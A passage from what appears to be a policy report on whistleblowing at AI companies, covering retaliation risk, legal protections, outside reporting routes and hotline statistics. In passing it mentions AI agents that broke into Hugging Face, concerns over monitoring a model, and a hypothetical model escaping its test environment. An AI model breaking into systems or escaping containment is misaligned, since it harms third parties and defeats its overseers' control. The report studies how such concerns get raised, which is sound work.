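If the report has a 10% chance of changing the company's decision, sending it makes sense only if the researcher would give up at least $1 million ($100,000 expected loss ÷ 0.10) to be certain of changing that decision. Doubling the chance of success to 20% lowers this figure to $500,000, and so does halving the chance of identification. A company that wants to hear about problems can therefore encourage reporting as much by acting on reports as by protecting the people who send them.

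The sum probably understates the deterrent. Most people dislike a small chance of a ruinous loss more than its average cost suggests, especially if much of their wealth is in one company's shares.

Real whistleblowers seem to worry about whether their report will achieve anything and whether they will be punished for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% of these people acted partly for moral reasons. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in 40–80% of cases. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases, and whistleblowing damaged the person's career prospects in 43–57%. The ranges reflect cases where the facts are unclear.

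These rates probably overstate the danger of an ordinary internal report. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours well-known cases, and a concern that a manager quietly fixes does not become well known. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, so the sample also provides little evidence about hotlines.

Much of what staff at AI companies could lose through retaliation is unvested equity, which the company has promised them but they haven't yet worked long enough to keep. Employees who lose their jobs normally forfeit this equity automatically, without any special clause. Many grants also have a cliff, a date before which nothing vests, so being dismissed the week before it can cost an employee far more than being dismissed the week after.

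Milder retaliation is harder to prove. A manager can give someone a poor review, a smaller grant of shares or a duller project, and each has many possible innocent explanations. An employee on a work visa who loses their job may have to leave the country.

AIWI advises insiders to ask how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem, and whether the report fits the company's commercial interests. The first question is especially useful because executives are more likely to welcome a report about a problem they didn't know about than an objection to a risk they have already accepted.

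### Whether a company's promise binds it

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, but an employee may not be able to enforce that promise in court. Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that no law or contract forbids. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Technology companies' contracts usually disclaim such rights.

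AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's January 2026 policy that extends protection beyond existing statutes. OpenAI also doesn't tell staff that its promise may be voluntary, and it doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers secret, over discussions of a report. In a retaliation case, those discussions might be the best evidence of why managers acted as they did.

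Statutes, including California's, can still protect an employee from retaliation when the company's promise does not. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, federal findings of retaliation have led to reinstatement, back pay and damages.

But OpenAI invites a much wider range of reports than these laws cover. For example, if OpenAI punished an employee for reporting that a new product could help people commit small-scale fraud, the employee might have only the company's promise to rely on.

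LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that AI companies can also neutralise whistleblower statutes through agreements they require employees to sign.

An unenforceable promise not to retaliate still gives employees some protection, because a company that publicly breaks it will find it harder to recruit and to persuade staff to use the hotline. But this protection depends on colleagues or the press being able to tell that the company broke its promise, and the company can usually keep them unsure by giving a different reason for a dismissal.

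### Digital Realty v. Somers

An employee can also lose legal protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans retaliation against whistleblowers who report violations of securities law, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court therefore held that the act did not protect Paul Somers, an executive who had complained to senior management and lost his job without ever contacting the SEC.

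Before the ruling, the SEC and most federal courts believed the act also protected internal reporters, according to Kohn, Petit and colleagues in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*. Those reporters can still use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it covers internal complaints mainly at listed companies. Someone at a privately held AI developer who reports a securities violation only through the hotline may therefore be protected by neither act.

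The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before they tell the company, or at the same time. Allison Herren Lee, a former SEC commissioner who now works with Kohn's law firm, calls this a "perverse incentive" in Schweller (2024), *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*. Companies that want to hear about problems first have as much reason to dislike the ruling as whistleblowers do.

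*Digital Realty* matters less for AI safety than its frequent mention in advice to AI staff might suggest. Dodd-Frank deals with securities law, so it would apply if a company misled investors about the safety of its models, but not if it only built a dangerous model. The ruling therefore took no protection away from employees whose only concern was that a model was dangerous, because Dodd-Frank had never covered them.

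### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill that would protect AI employees who report, internally or externally, violations of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this danger standard for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

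An engineer who reported through a hotline that a model could break out of its test environment would therefore need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and would not have to identify a broken law or meet SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk. The bill also bars companies from using agreements signed in advance to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

The act would make punishment less likely and reduce a punished reporter's losses by offering compensation, but it would not make reporters harder to identify or their reports more likely to succeed.

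Compensation might also come late, because the bill provides relief only once the employee wins. AIWI wants judges to be able to intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation has occurred, as California already allows. AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (AIWI and CARMA, 2026) propose five categories of amendments but think the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong legislation.

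The act is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and the House of Representatives has a companion bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought it gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

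### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented threat to an AI employee's equity was over criticizing the company after leaving, not over an internal report. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo says the exit paperwork and his communications with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity.

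OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreements and promised to change its policies. Its leaders also said they had not known about the terms. Kokotajlo found this claim concerning because some of those leaders had signed off on the policies.

There is no public sign that Kokotajlo used the Integrity Line, which OpenAI had introduced only that spring. According to *The New York Times*, which Mowshowitz quotes, he had raised his concerns under his own name, telling chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed.

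The agreements still affected the decision whether to report. An employee who expected to leave if a report failed risked losing equity they had already earned unless they stayed silent after leaving. OpenAI's reversal removed much of that threat, but employees could still lose unvested equity in an ordinary dismissal.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that the company's defences against espionage, especially by the Chinese state, were inadequate. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

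OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner. Its main stated reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers months earlier. Aschenbrenner says he had removed the confidential information and that the company could point only to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 as confidential, which it had already discussed publicly. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned.

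Mowshowitz stresses that this is only one side of the story. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure. Nobody has published the records that would show whether they had.

Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the directors under his own name, not through a hotline. If his account is right, an anonymous message might have protected him better, although its content might still have identified him because few people may have held such specific views about the company's security. He lost close to $1 million in equity because he was dismissed just before his vesting cliff. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

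### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who describe the case, argue that it is almost impossible to prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Timing alone can't prove it. It is not publicly known whether the executive used the Integrity Line.

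The dispute over three other safety staff began on 1 October, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

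Each gave a different account of the reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch. The three say that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
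- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She says she opened the email by accident and reported the mistake within minutes.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and feared that the company would use their case to justify giving outside auditors less access.

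OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

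OpenAI's position is reasonable in principle, because a company that develops dangerous technology needs staff to follow confidentiality rules. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2024 that the company's tolerance of open debate about AI risk depended on those rules. But safety researchers handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders as part of their work, so a company that searches their communications has a good chance of finding a breach. Unless outsiders know whether OpenAI dismisses other staff for similar breaches, they can't tell whether it enforced a rule fairly or used one as a pretext.

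None of these accounts mentions the Integrity Line, and it is not known whether any of the three used it. They addressed their letter to the committee that can halt a release, but sent it after losing their jobs.

| Case | Employee's account | OpenAI's account | Hotline use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Would lose vested equity unless he signed a ban on criticism | Did not intend to enforce the terms and promised to change them | No public sign of it |
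| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Lost his job because he sent a security memo to the board | Dismissed him for leaking; his concerns were not the cause | No public sign of it; he wrote to the board directly |
| Safety executive, January 2026 | Denies the discrimination allegation | Dismissed her for sexual discrimination, not her objections | Not known |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, autumn 2026 | Did nothing outside their jobs; Balesni believes they put safety before the company's interests | Breached rules on sensitive information | Not known |

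A chilling effect can occur whichever account is right. Staff who hear that OpenAI removed well-known safety researchers, but not exactly what the researchers did, can't tell which conduct to avoid, so some will avoid raising concerns at all. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold details, including the privacy of the people involved, but withholding them still discourages reporting.

These four cases, all from OpenAI, can't show how the company treats people who use its hotline. Journalists have no dismissal to cover when someone reports anonymously and isn't identified, or raises a concern openly and wins the argument. The cases are also poor evidence that OpenAI treats staff worse than its competitors do, because it has attracted far more press attention than most of them.

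### Do internal reporters face more retaliation?

Two statistics seem to show that reporting internally is especially dangerous. About 75% of people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first reported internally, but people who reported internally account for about 95% of documented retaliation cases.

If both figures described the same population, the calculation would be simple. Imagine 1,000 people who report wrongdoing, of whom 750 first tell their employer and 250 go straight to the regulator. If 100 of them suffer retaliation, 95 come from the first group and 5 from the second. The rates are:

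- Internal first: 95 ÷ 750 = 12.7%
- Straight to the regulator: 5 ÷ 250 = 2.0%

Internal reporters would face about 6.3 times the rate of retaliation. The choice of 100 cases makes no difference to the ratio.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's annual reports on its award programme, which pays people whose information leads to large penalties. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023), a critique of the programme's secrecy, states that every report from the 2014 financial year until 2021 gave the share of insiders given awards who had first reported internally, and that the SEC then dropped the figure without explanation. The 75% appears to come from the 2021 report, since a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, describes that year's share as down from a historical 80% or more.

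Earlier figures were higher, but the SEC did not always count the same thing. According to Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends*, the 2015 figure of about 80% included people who only knew that the company was aware of the problem. The *National Law Review* reported a share of about 85% of all recipients up to early 2018. For 2019, the SEC (2020) reported seven out of eight, so one person could have changed that year's share by more than 12 percentage points.

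The 95% comes from Kohn and colleagues, who reviewed published court and agency decisions under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley from 2010 to 2018. In 19 cases, the court or agency found that the employer had illegally retaliated. Eighteen of these employees (95%) had suffered retaliation solely for reporting internally, and one for reporting both internally and externally. In a larger set of 102 cases, not all of which ended in a finding of retaliation, 91% involved internal reports alone, 5% external reports alone, and 4% both.

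With only nineteen cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 74% to nearly 100%. These cases alone therefore can't rule out a share of 75%, at which internal reporters would face no extra risk. The larger set is more convincing on this point because 95% of those employees had reported internally at least once.

The main problem is that the SEC's figure leaves out most internal reporters, which a bigger sample would not fix. Everyone who receives an award has gone to the SEC, so the 75% excludes anyone who tells a compliance officer about a problem, sees the company fix it and never contacts a regulator. That person can still appear in the 95% if they suffer retaliation and sue. The true share of reporters who go to their employer first is therefore probably well above 75%, and the ratio is very sensitive to that share.

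| Share of all reporters who first report internally | Basis for the share | Implied retaliation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | False Claims Act lawsuits | 19 |
| 75% | The usual SEC figure | 6.3 |
| 85% | SEC award recipients up to early 2018 | 3.4 |
| 95% | Hypothetical | 1 |

The 50% figure comes from Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), who studied lawsuits over fraud against the US government. They also found that companies with weaker governance were more likely to retaliate, and that whistleblowers there were less likely to report internally. People may therefore avoid internal channels at the companies where using them is most dangerous, which would make internal reporting look safer than it is.

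Matching the two groups more closely can reverse the result. If the comparison includes only people who went to the government, as every award recipient did, the larger set has about four employees who reported both internally and externally and five who reported only externally. Dividing by the SEC's shares gives 4 ÷ 75 and 5 ÷ 25, so those who also reported internally would face retaliation at about a quarter of the rate of those who reported only externally. Nine cases can't support that conclusion either, and the categories still don't quite match, because Kohn and colleagues count someone punished for an internal report as internal even if they later went to the SEC.

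Schweller quotes Kohn on the "disproportionate rate of retaliation faced by internal whistleblowers", but the study counts only retaliation cases, not everyone who reported, so it can't establish a rate. Kohn is also a lawyer for whistleblowers and chairs a group that campaigns for stronger protection. That doesn't make the counts wrong. They show that internal reporters need legal protection, but not that an employee would be safer going straight to a regulator.

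That route might be safer because the SEC accepts anonymous tips. An employer may never learn that an employee has contacted the agency, and a company can't deliberately punish a reporter it hasn't identified. Kohn and colleagues themselves suggest that anonymity has reduced retaliation against external whistleblowers. If so, an anonymous hotline report could offer some of the same protection, and whether the employer can identify the reporter may matter more than whether the report goes to the company or the government.

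## Taking a concern outside the company

Employees can also take a concern to a government authority, an independent adviser or the press. Even if nobody does, the possibility can change how a company treats internal reports, because it makes ignoring them riskier.

### How an outside route affects the inside one

Suppose a researcher reports that the company skipped a test its safety framework requires. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the researcher will go to the California Attorney General if it does nothing, and a 20% chance that the Attorney General would then win SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected cost of ignoring the report is:

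0.50 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

A company that cared only about money would run the missing test if it cost $50,000, but would not accept a delay that cost $5 million. The possible loss would have to reach $50 million to justify the delay. Bad publicity or a failed share sale could cost that much, but the fine could not. The threat of a report to California therefore works best on problems that are cheap to fix.

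The threat of going outside the company also depends on the reporter knowing that the company has done nothing. SB 53's monthly updates help because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, an employee who finds the response insufficient can follow up outside the company.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group cited by AIWI, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers do not have to pass complaints to the government. This is sensible for fraud, since a regulator can obtain the records and punish the offender, but less so for a dangerous model that breaks no law, because the company may be the only body able to fix it.

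Companies worry about staff taking concerns outside. OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report internally so that it can understand problems early and learn from them. If staff took every dispute to a regulator, managers might stop writing down their doubts and share risk assessments with fewer people, leaving fewer employees who know enough to report a problem. An outside report can also spread dangerous information, such as a working method for getting past a model's biological safeguards, which is hazardous even when a regulator holds it.

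The worry about dangerous information is a good reason to choose the recipient carefully and leave out technical details they do not need. It is a much stronger objection to telling a newspaper than to telling an agency with secure systems. The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, but a company can reduce it by answering internal reports well, since people who get a good answer have less reason to go outside the company.

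### American authorities

The California Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline. In its policy, OpenAI suggests the hotline for reports that the company has broken SB 53 and for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". According to the Institute for Law & AI, the office refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. A covered employee can lawfully warn the state about a dangerous model even if nobody has broken a law, but the Attorney General then has no clear mandate to intervene.

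The institute also notes that the law does not require the state's own channels to offer anonymity or confidentiality. California therefore requires OpenAI to accept anonymous reports but does not guarantee anonymity to someone who calls the Attorney General.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who thinks the company has concealed an incident can report this to the office. But SB 53 does not list the office among the recipients of warnings about catastrophic risk, so a covered employee has to send those elsewhere. The institute finds this separation unusual and adds that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

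SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to a "federal authority". In January 2026 the institute found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over such risks. OpenAI names three federal agencies in its policy, but two of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Labor Relations Board, deal with discrimination and labour disputes. Those two might help an employee the company has mistreated, but they have no particular role in assessing a model's risks.

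The third is the SEC, which may become more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they publish before listing, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher who knows that a prospectus understates what the company's own tests found could report a possible securities violation. But if the company described the danger honestly, the SEC would have little to investigate.

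Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and pass laws that bind every American developer. An individual member can do much less. The lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI in 2024, for example, could not compel answers. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that "federal authority" in SB 53 may not include members of Congress. If so, the law would not protect an employee who told a senator about a lawful but dangerous project. OpenAI's policy does name Congress, so it may promise more protection than SB 53 provides.

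### The EU AI Office

In late November 2025, the European Commission opened a reporting tool at its AI Office for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models or certain other AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible, so the tool is open to the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out.

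People can report anonymously to the European Commission in any official EU language and attach documents. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which reporters can follow their case and answer questions without giving their names. This is much like a company hotline, but the recipient is outside the company and has legal powers over it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A company could still train and use the model in California, but losing the European market would cost it far more than California's fine.

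The tool covers only breaches of the AI Act, so a complaint that the whole industry was moving too fast probably would not qualify.

The EU's protection against retaliation takes effect through member states' laws, which adds a complication for staff in the United States. AIWI says that American insiders who report to the AI Office may be protected under the SEC's whistleblower programme, but only through a separate procedure, and advises them to consult a lawyer first. The European Commission also runs a similar complaints tool for the AI Act that requires a name and contact details, so reporters should check which form they are using.

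| Recipient | What it can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Refer a report for investigation; seek penalties for some violations of SB 53 | No clear mandate if nobody has broken a law; no guarantee of anonymity |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports of violations, including concealed incidents | No clear power to order changes; not a listed recipient for catastrophic-risk warnings |
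| SEC | Investigate whether a company misled investors | Little to investigate if the company disclosed the danger |
| Members of Congress | Question companies, seek hearings, propose laws | Cannot order a company to act; SB 53 may not protect the reporter |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, and seek fines or restrictions in the EU | Only breaches of the AI Act |

### When EU law protects going to the press

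The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who disclose a breach of EU law publicly, for example to a journalist, but only if at least one of three conditions applies:

- They reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example.
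- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably fail, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

OpenAI summarises these conditions for its EU staff, but it states the first more loosely than the law does. Its summary describes someone who has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. An employee could conclude that an unanswered message to the Integrity Line is enough, but the directive also requires a report to an authority. Someone who relied on the summary and went to a newspaper could lose their protection, unless another condition applied.

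The first condition also takes too long to meet for many concerns about a model. If a researcher reports a danger to the AI Office 14 days before a release, the office's three months will end long after the model goes on sale. The researcher would have to rely on the danger being imminent or obvious, and experts often disagree about whether it is.

California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A researcher in California who reveals confidential information to a reporter therefore takes a much larger legal risk than one who sends it to the Attorney General.

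### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. Its definition of an authority includes any government body that enforces laws or is legally authorised to receive reports. Anthropic's clause refers to reporting potential violations of law.

That difference matters when no rule has been broken, such as when a researcher believes that the decision to train the next model is reckless. OpenAI's wording clearly allows the researcher to tell the Attorney General, while Anthropic's does not clearly cover it. The difference may be small for covered employees, because SB 53 forbids frontier developers to stop them from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority, whatever the company's policy says. It matters more for other staff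 and for dangers below the statute's thresholds. Narrow wording can also lead covered employees to think they have fewer rights than they do.

OpenAI's clause has gaps too. It lists national, federal, state and local bodies, and only the appendix for staff in the EU mentions EU authorities. An American employee would have to read the list broadly to include the EU's AI Office. The clause also does not cover independent evaluators such as METR, and contact with them was part of the dispute over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals.

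### Advice for people who are unsure

An employee may not know whether a problem is serious enough to report. Colleagues could often tell them, but asking would make a later anonymous report easier to trace.

AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts through a secure platform. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. AIWI designed the service for questions that people can ask without revealing confidential information. For example, a researcher could ask, without naming the company or the model, whether a biology test is likely to miss a dangerous ability if it doesn't let the model reason step by step.

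This keeps the researcher from breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it limits the answer. An expert can explain that such a test is usually too weak, but can't say whether this model is dangerous without seeing the results. The service is therefore more useful for deciding whether to report a concern than for proving it is right.

Psst, the non-profit that worked with Harvard on collective reporting, supports whistleblowers throughout the technology industry. It offers an encrypted digital safe where people can store what they know while they decide whether to act, alone or with others. Unlike Third Opinion, the safe is meant to hold the information itself, so employees need to check more carefully what their contracts and the law allow them to deposit. A lawyer can advise them on this, and AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with lawyers who work for free. AIWI also offers grants towards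 whistleblowers' defence.

In 2024 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline outside the companies, where staff could talk through a worry with experts before deciding whether to make a formal report. It would suit people who have only a vague sense that something is wrong. The hotline would need strict confidentiality rules, since a caller explaining a technical problem could easily reveal a trade secret or a dangerous method.

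There is little evidence about how well these options work. No usage figures are known for Third Opinion or Psst, and the outside hotline remains a proposal.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Outside advice can help someone who doubts their own judgment, but Jacob Coxon had no such doubt when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, he told Mills, and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested.

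Coxon objected to the race between companies and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it might eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". In posts quoted by CTech, he wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but believed it had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he was concerned about future systems and did not think that today's threatened civilisation.

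It is not publicly known whether Coxon raised this internally before he left. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) asks whether working from within would have been better, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. The question is fair because a company that loses its most worried researchers may become less careful.

But Anthropic's leaders already knew about the danger, so an internal report would have told them little. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Four days after the resignation, chief executive Dario Amodei said that an extra year or two spent advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News,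 *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting training. Anthropic's board would probably have answered a report with the company's existing argument against pausing unilaterally.

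No internal channel could have resolved the whole concern, because getting competitors to slow down would take an agreement between companies or a law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism for pacing development. An internal channel could still have shown the directors how many employees shared Coxon's fear, which might have strengthened the case for Anthropic to slow down on its own. Anthropic paused releases two months later, but there is no evidence that Coxon's resignation caused the pause.

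Within days of the resignation, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their ideas ranged from a select committee to a ban on superintelligence. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them.

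Coxon reached far more people than any hotline report could have, but he can no longer see what happens inside Anthropic. If the company starts skipping steps in its oversight, as he fears, someone who still works there will have to notice and report it.

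## What has been measured about reporting channels

AI companies have published almost nothing about how often staff use their reporting channels or what comes of the reports. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, where researchers and hotline vendors have studied millions of reports, mainly about harassment, fraud and other misconduct.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest academic study of internal reporting, analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. It found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to a summary by the anti-corruption research centre U4. The data came from NAVEX, the vendor that Anthropic uses, and covered about 15 years, according to Fox, in *Advantages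 of a Whistleblower Reporting System*.

Stubben and Welch conclude in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary for a Columbia Law School blog, that a large number of reports does not necessarily mean a company has more problems, but instead indicates that management is trying to get ahead of lawsuits and violations. The data support the first claim, but a correlation is not enough to establish the second.

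Stubben and Welch's study was observational, so something else, most obviously good management, could explain both the high number of reports and the lack of lawsuits. A well-run company may tell its staff about the hotline, answer the reports it gets, and also break fewer rules. According to a NAVEX Global (2018) article about the research, companies with active systems were typically older and more profitable. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but not for everything that makes a company well run. Lawsuits could also reduce reporting, if a company facing them discourages its staff from putting problems in writing.

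Fraud examiners report larger effects. *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2024* (Sen, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) cites a global study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which tips exposed 43% of fraud cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. The association suggests that training and a hotline together cut detection time by about six months and losses by half. The same objection applies, because organisations choose whether to have a hotline. The study also can't include undiscovered fraud.

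Experiments would give better evidence, but they are rarely done on real companies. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of what happens when a company punishes misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as companies usually do, according to the paper. A reporting system may then do harm. The paper also warns that such systems might create an "erroneous impression of compliance", a concern that applies to AI companies too. A regulator or new recruit who hears that a company has an anonymous hotline may assume that somebody is dealing with the reports.

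### Does anyone answer?

Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested whether hotlines work by sending inquiries about four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies (*Paper Versus Practice*, 2020). ProMarket reports that a fifth of the companies had impediments such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced messages. An employee at one of these roughly 50 companies might have given up before anybody read the complaint.

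In an earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes points out that the US Department of Justice had hired a specialist to help judge compliance programmes, tacitly acknowledging that some exist only on paper.

Soltes controlled what he sent, which makes differences in the replies easier to attribute to the companies. Real reports differ from company to company, so a slow answer may only mean that the case was hard. But his cases gave companies no real problem to fix, so he could test only whether a channel receives a report and responds to it, not whether the company would fix a serious problem.

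### What happens to an ordinary report

NAVEX publishes the most detailed figures on what happens after a report arrives. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 client organisations received in 2025. Those organisations employ about 77 million people. For most measures, NAVEX calculates a figure for each organisation and takes the median, so that a few very large clients don't dominate the results.

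| Median organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 54% | 55% |
| Share of anonymous reports that the reporter followed up | 26% | 31% |
| Substantiation rate, all reports | 46% | 44% |
| Substantiation rate, named reports | 50% | 50% |
| Substantiation rate, anonymous reports | 34% | 34% |
| Days to close a case | 21 | 28 |

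NAVEX sells hotlines and presents rising report numbers as good news, so its commentary warrants more caution than its counts. The closest check on its figures comes from a competitor, Safecall (2026), which found that 56% of its own cases were anonymous.

The two vendors' figures agree partly by coincidence, because Safecall gives the anonymous share of all cases and NAVEX gives the share at its median client. Most reports at a typical NAVEX client are anonymous, but adding up NAVEX's figures for each type of report suggests that only about 28% of all the reports in its database were. The overall share is lower because many reports reach NAVEX's clients in person, by email or through a manager, and people rarely make those anonymously.

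When investigators reach a finding on an anonymous report, they conclude that it was at least partly true about a third of the time, compared with half the time for named reports. This gap could exist even if anonymous reporters are just as honest. People with strong evidence may be more willing to give their names, and investigators can question a named reporter whenever they like, whereas about 70% of anonymous reports get no follow-up from the person who sent them.

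The real gap in usefulness may be wider than these figures suggest, because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports and closes 20 because they are too vague to investigate. If it substantiates 34% of the other 80, it has confirmed about 27 of the 100, but NAVEX would still count its substantiation rate as 34%.

### How to read a report count

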